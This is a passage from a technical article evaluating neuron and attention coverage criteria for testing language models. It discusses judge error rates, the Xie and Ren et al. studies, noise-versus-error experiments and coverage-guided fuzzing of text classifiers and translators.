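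The judge is then the test oracle, and its mistakes affect the results most when errors are rare. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, and the judge misjudges 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It will report 45 of the 50 errors, along with 95 right answers, so only about a third of its reports are genuine. If an update halves the number of errors to 25, the number of reports falls only from 140 to 120, which makes the improvement look much smaller than it is. Testers can correct for this by having people label a random sample of the answers and measuring how often the judge is wrong, separately for right and wrong answers.

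A fixed judge might also be wrong about the same things as the tested model, particularly if the same company trained both. The test would then report few failures, as differential testing does with two similar networks, and testers couldn't tell whether the model made few errors or the judge missed them.

### Which activations to count

Xie and colleagues proposed nine coverage criteria for language models. Three of them adapt neuron coverage and top-*k* coverage to a model that produces one token at a time. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3 while the model writes five tokens, and the threshold is 0.75. Under instant coverage, the test covers the neuron because at least one value exceeds the threshold. Frequent coverage requires more than *r* values above the threshold, so with *r* = 2 the test does not cover the neuron.

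Longer answers make both criteria easier to satisfy, because each additional token gives a neuron another chance to count as covered. A prompt that asks for an essay may therefore raise coverage more than one that asks for a date, even if the model gets only the date wrong.

Four criteria apply to attention heads. A head outputs a long list of numbers, so Xie and colleagues reduce the list to a single statistic, such as its mean or variance, and divide the range of that statistic into sections, as in *k*-multisection coverage. Each statistic discards some information. For example, the lists (1, 3) and (2, 2) have the same mean but different variances. The last two criteria similarly divide the ranges of the model's uncertainty about the next token and the likelihood of its output. They require the model's probabilities but not its activations.

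Xie and colleagues tested whether the criteria are sensitive to content by generating sets of 1,000 prompts from questions in one, two, three or all categories of TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly. More categories generally meant higher coverage. On the smaller of two Llama 2 models, instant coverage rose from 90.8% with one category to 99.6% with all of them. Because a single category already activates nine tenths of the neurons, there is little room to distinguish test suites by this measure. Coverage under one of the attention criteria rose from 18.3% to 29.3%.

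Xie and colleagues report that their criteria also helped find errors when used to rank prompts or to guide a fuzzer. Their fuzzing experiment includes a control that most earlier ones lacked, a fuzzer that chooses at random which altered prompts to keep. However, the fuzzer alters prompts by deleting, inserting or swapping words, and deleting the word "not" can reverse the correct answer.

### Errors compared with noise

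In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) gave the older criteria a more thorough test on language models. They included neuron coverage, *k*-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, and two versions of NLC, the measure based on covariance. One version adds an input only if it raises the score. They also tested causality-aware coverage, which treats the connections between neurons as possible causal links and measures the share of them that show up as statistical dependence in the test data. Lei Ma, who helped devise DeepGauge and LeCov, also took part in the study.

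Ren and colleagues left out several criteria because of their computational demands. DeepCT and DeepPath track too many combinations. Sign-sign coverage compares every input with every other, about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 texts. NLC is manageable, but needs a separate number for every pair of neurons in a layer, or almost 17 million for a layer of 4,096.

The tests covered three models that mainly classify text (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT), two that write it (GPT-2 and Llama), and one that turns one text into another (T5). Most of the published results are for BERT, T5 and Llama 2. The four classification tasks were sorting news by topic, recognising sentiment, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two tasks were translation and summarisation. All of these models are small or old compared with those in use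 in 2026. BERT dates from 2018 and has 110 million parameters, while the Llama model has 7 billion.

Ren and colleagues counted the outputs of both the attention and feed-forward parts as neurons, and averaged each neuron's activations over all tokens. The neuron in the example above averages 0.46, so it would count as inactive at a threshold of 0.75. Averaging removes the advantage of long texts but can hide a strong response to one decisive word.

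The main experiment separates the effect of errors from the effect of merely adding texts. Ren and colleagues took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. In the noise set, the alterations left the model's answer unchanged, as when "How" became "Htow". In the error set, similar alterations made the answer wrong, as when "medicine" became "medicwne". They added each set to the originals and measured how much coverage rose. In each pair below, the first figure is the rise in percentage points from noise and the second is the rise from errors:

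| Criterion | Llama and GPT-2 type | BERT type | T5 type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 1.9, 4.1 | 2.4, 2.6 | 2.8, 3.0 |
| *k*-multisection coverage (100 sections) | 3.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.9 | 4.2, 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6, 22.1 | 19.3, 19.8 | 20.8, 19.9 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8, 22.6 | 19.4, 20.1 | 20.6, 20.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.7, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.6 |

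Noise alone accounts for nearly all of the increase. Errors add only a tiny amount of coverage, whether the figure used is the 0.32% in the paper's abstract, the 0.28% in its discussion of the results, or the average of about 0.23 percentage points across the changes printed in the paper. The clearest exception is neuron coverage on the models that write text, where errors raised coverage about twice as much as noise did.

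Excluding NLC and cases where coverage could not rise, the difference between errors and noise was statistically significant in 16 of 20 comparisons. The criteria therefore respond to errors, but far too weakly to be useful. A tester who sees boundary coverage rise by 20 points after adding new texts cannot tell whether the model got them all right or all wrong. This experiment is more convincing than those that added adversarial examples without a comparison set, because its noisy texts come from the same originals as the error-inducing texts and differ from those originals in similar ways.

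### Two tests of variety

A test suite can contain many errors without being varied, as Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argued for images. Ren and colleagues therefore also checked whether more varied suites get higher coverage, adapting the experiment with noisy copies that Yuan and colleagues had used for NLC. The original texts should score highest, followed by a large set of altered copies of a few texts, and then a smaller set of such copies. With eleven versions of the criteria and three models, 26 of the 33 configurations for the classification tasks gave the expected order, as did 18 of the 22 for translation and summarisation.

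The classification results are even more favourable in the only comparison that tests variety against size, which is between the original texts and the larger set of copies. There, 30 of the 33 configurations ranked the original texts higher. Most of the older criteria had failed this comparison on images. NLC, which Yuan and colleagues had designed to pass such a test, gave the full expected order for only one of the three language models.

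The second test concerned class balance. A suite of 5,000 texts from two classes should score higher than one of 5,000 texts from a single class, which should score higher than one of 2,500 texts from that same class. This held in 30 of 33 configurations. In two of the three exceptions, neuron coverage with a low threshold was already close to 100% on BERT.

Testers probably do not need coverage to tell whether a suite is balanced. The model had classified every text in this test correctly, so counting how often it gave each answer would have shown which suite was balanced. The first test is more relevant, since a tester may not notice that thousands of prompts are rewordings of a few. But a set of near-copies is an extreme case, and the test does not show whether coverage can rank two ordinary suites that differ moderately.

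### Guiding a search for failures

Finally, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a fuzzer. It started from 1,000 texts and produced 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Texts that raised coverage went back into the queue for further changes. For the classification tasks, the paper reports how many of the new texts changed the model's answer:

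| Guidance | Texts that changed the answer | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s |

The combined guidance raised the share from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more failures than without guidance. The paper's abstract gives this gain as 4.56%, while the introduction gives 3.35%, which matches none of the published comparisons. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 failures, which could easily be chance.

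A gain of 29% would be useful, but coverage may not explain all of it. As the paper describes it, only the guided searches could change a text more than once, which may also have been true in the TensorFuzz experiments. The combined guidance kept a text if any of the three criteria rose, so it probably kept the most texts for further changes. Repeated changes are also more likely to alter a text's meaning, in which case a new answer may be correct. A random control like the one in LeCov would have shown how much coverage contributed.

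For translation and summarisation, Ren and colleagues measured failures by the fall in BLEU, a score that counts how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. BLEU fell by 7.11% without guidance and by 10.65% with all three criteria, which took more than two hours. Like other simple comparisons of free text, BLEU can fall when only the wording changes. If the fuzzer replaces "big" with "large" in a sentence, the translation may still be good but share fewer words with the reference.
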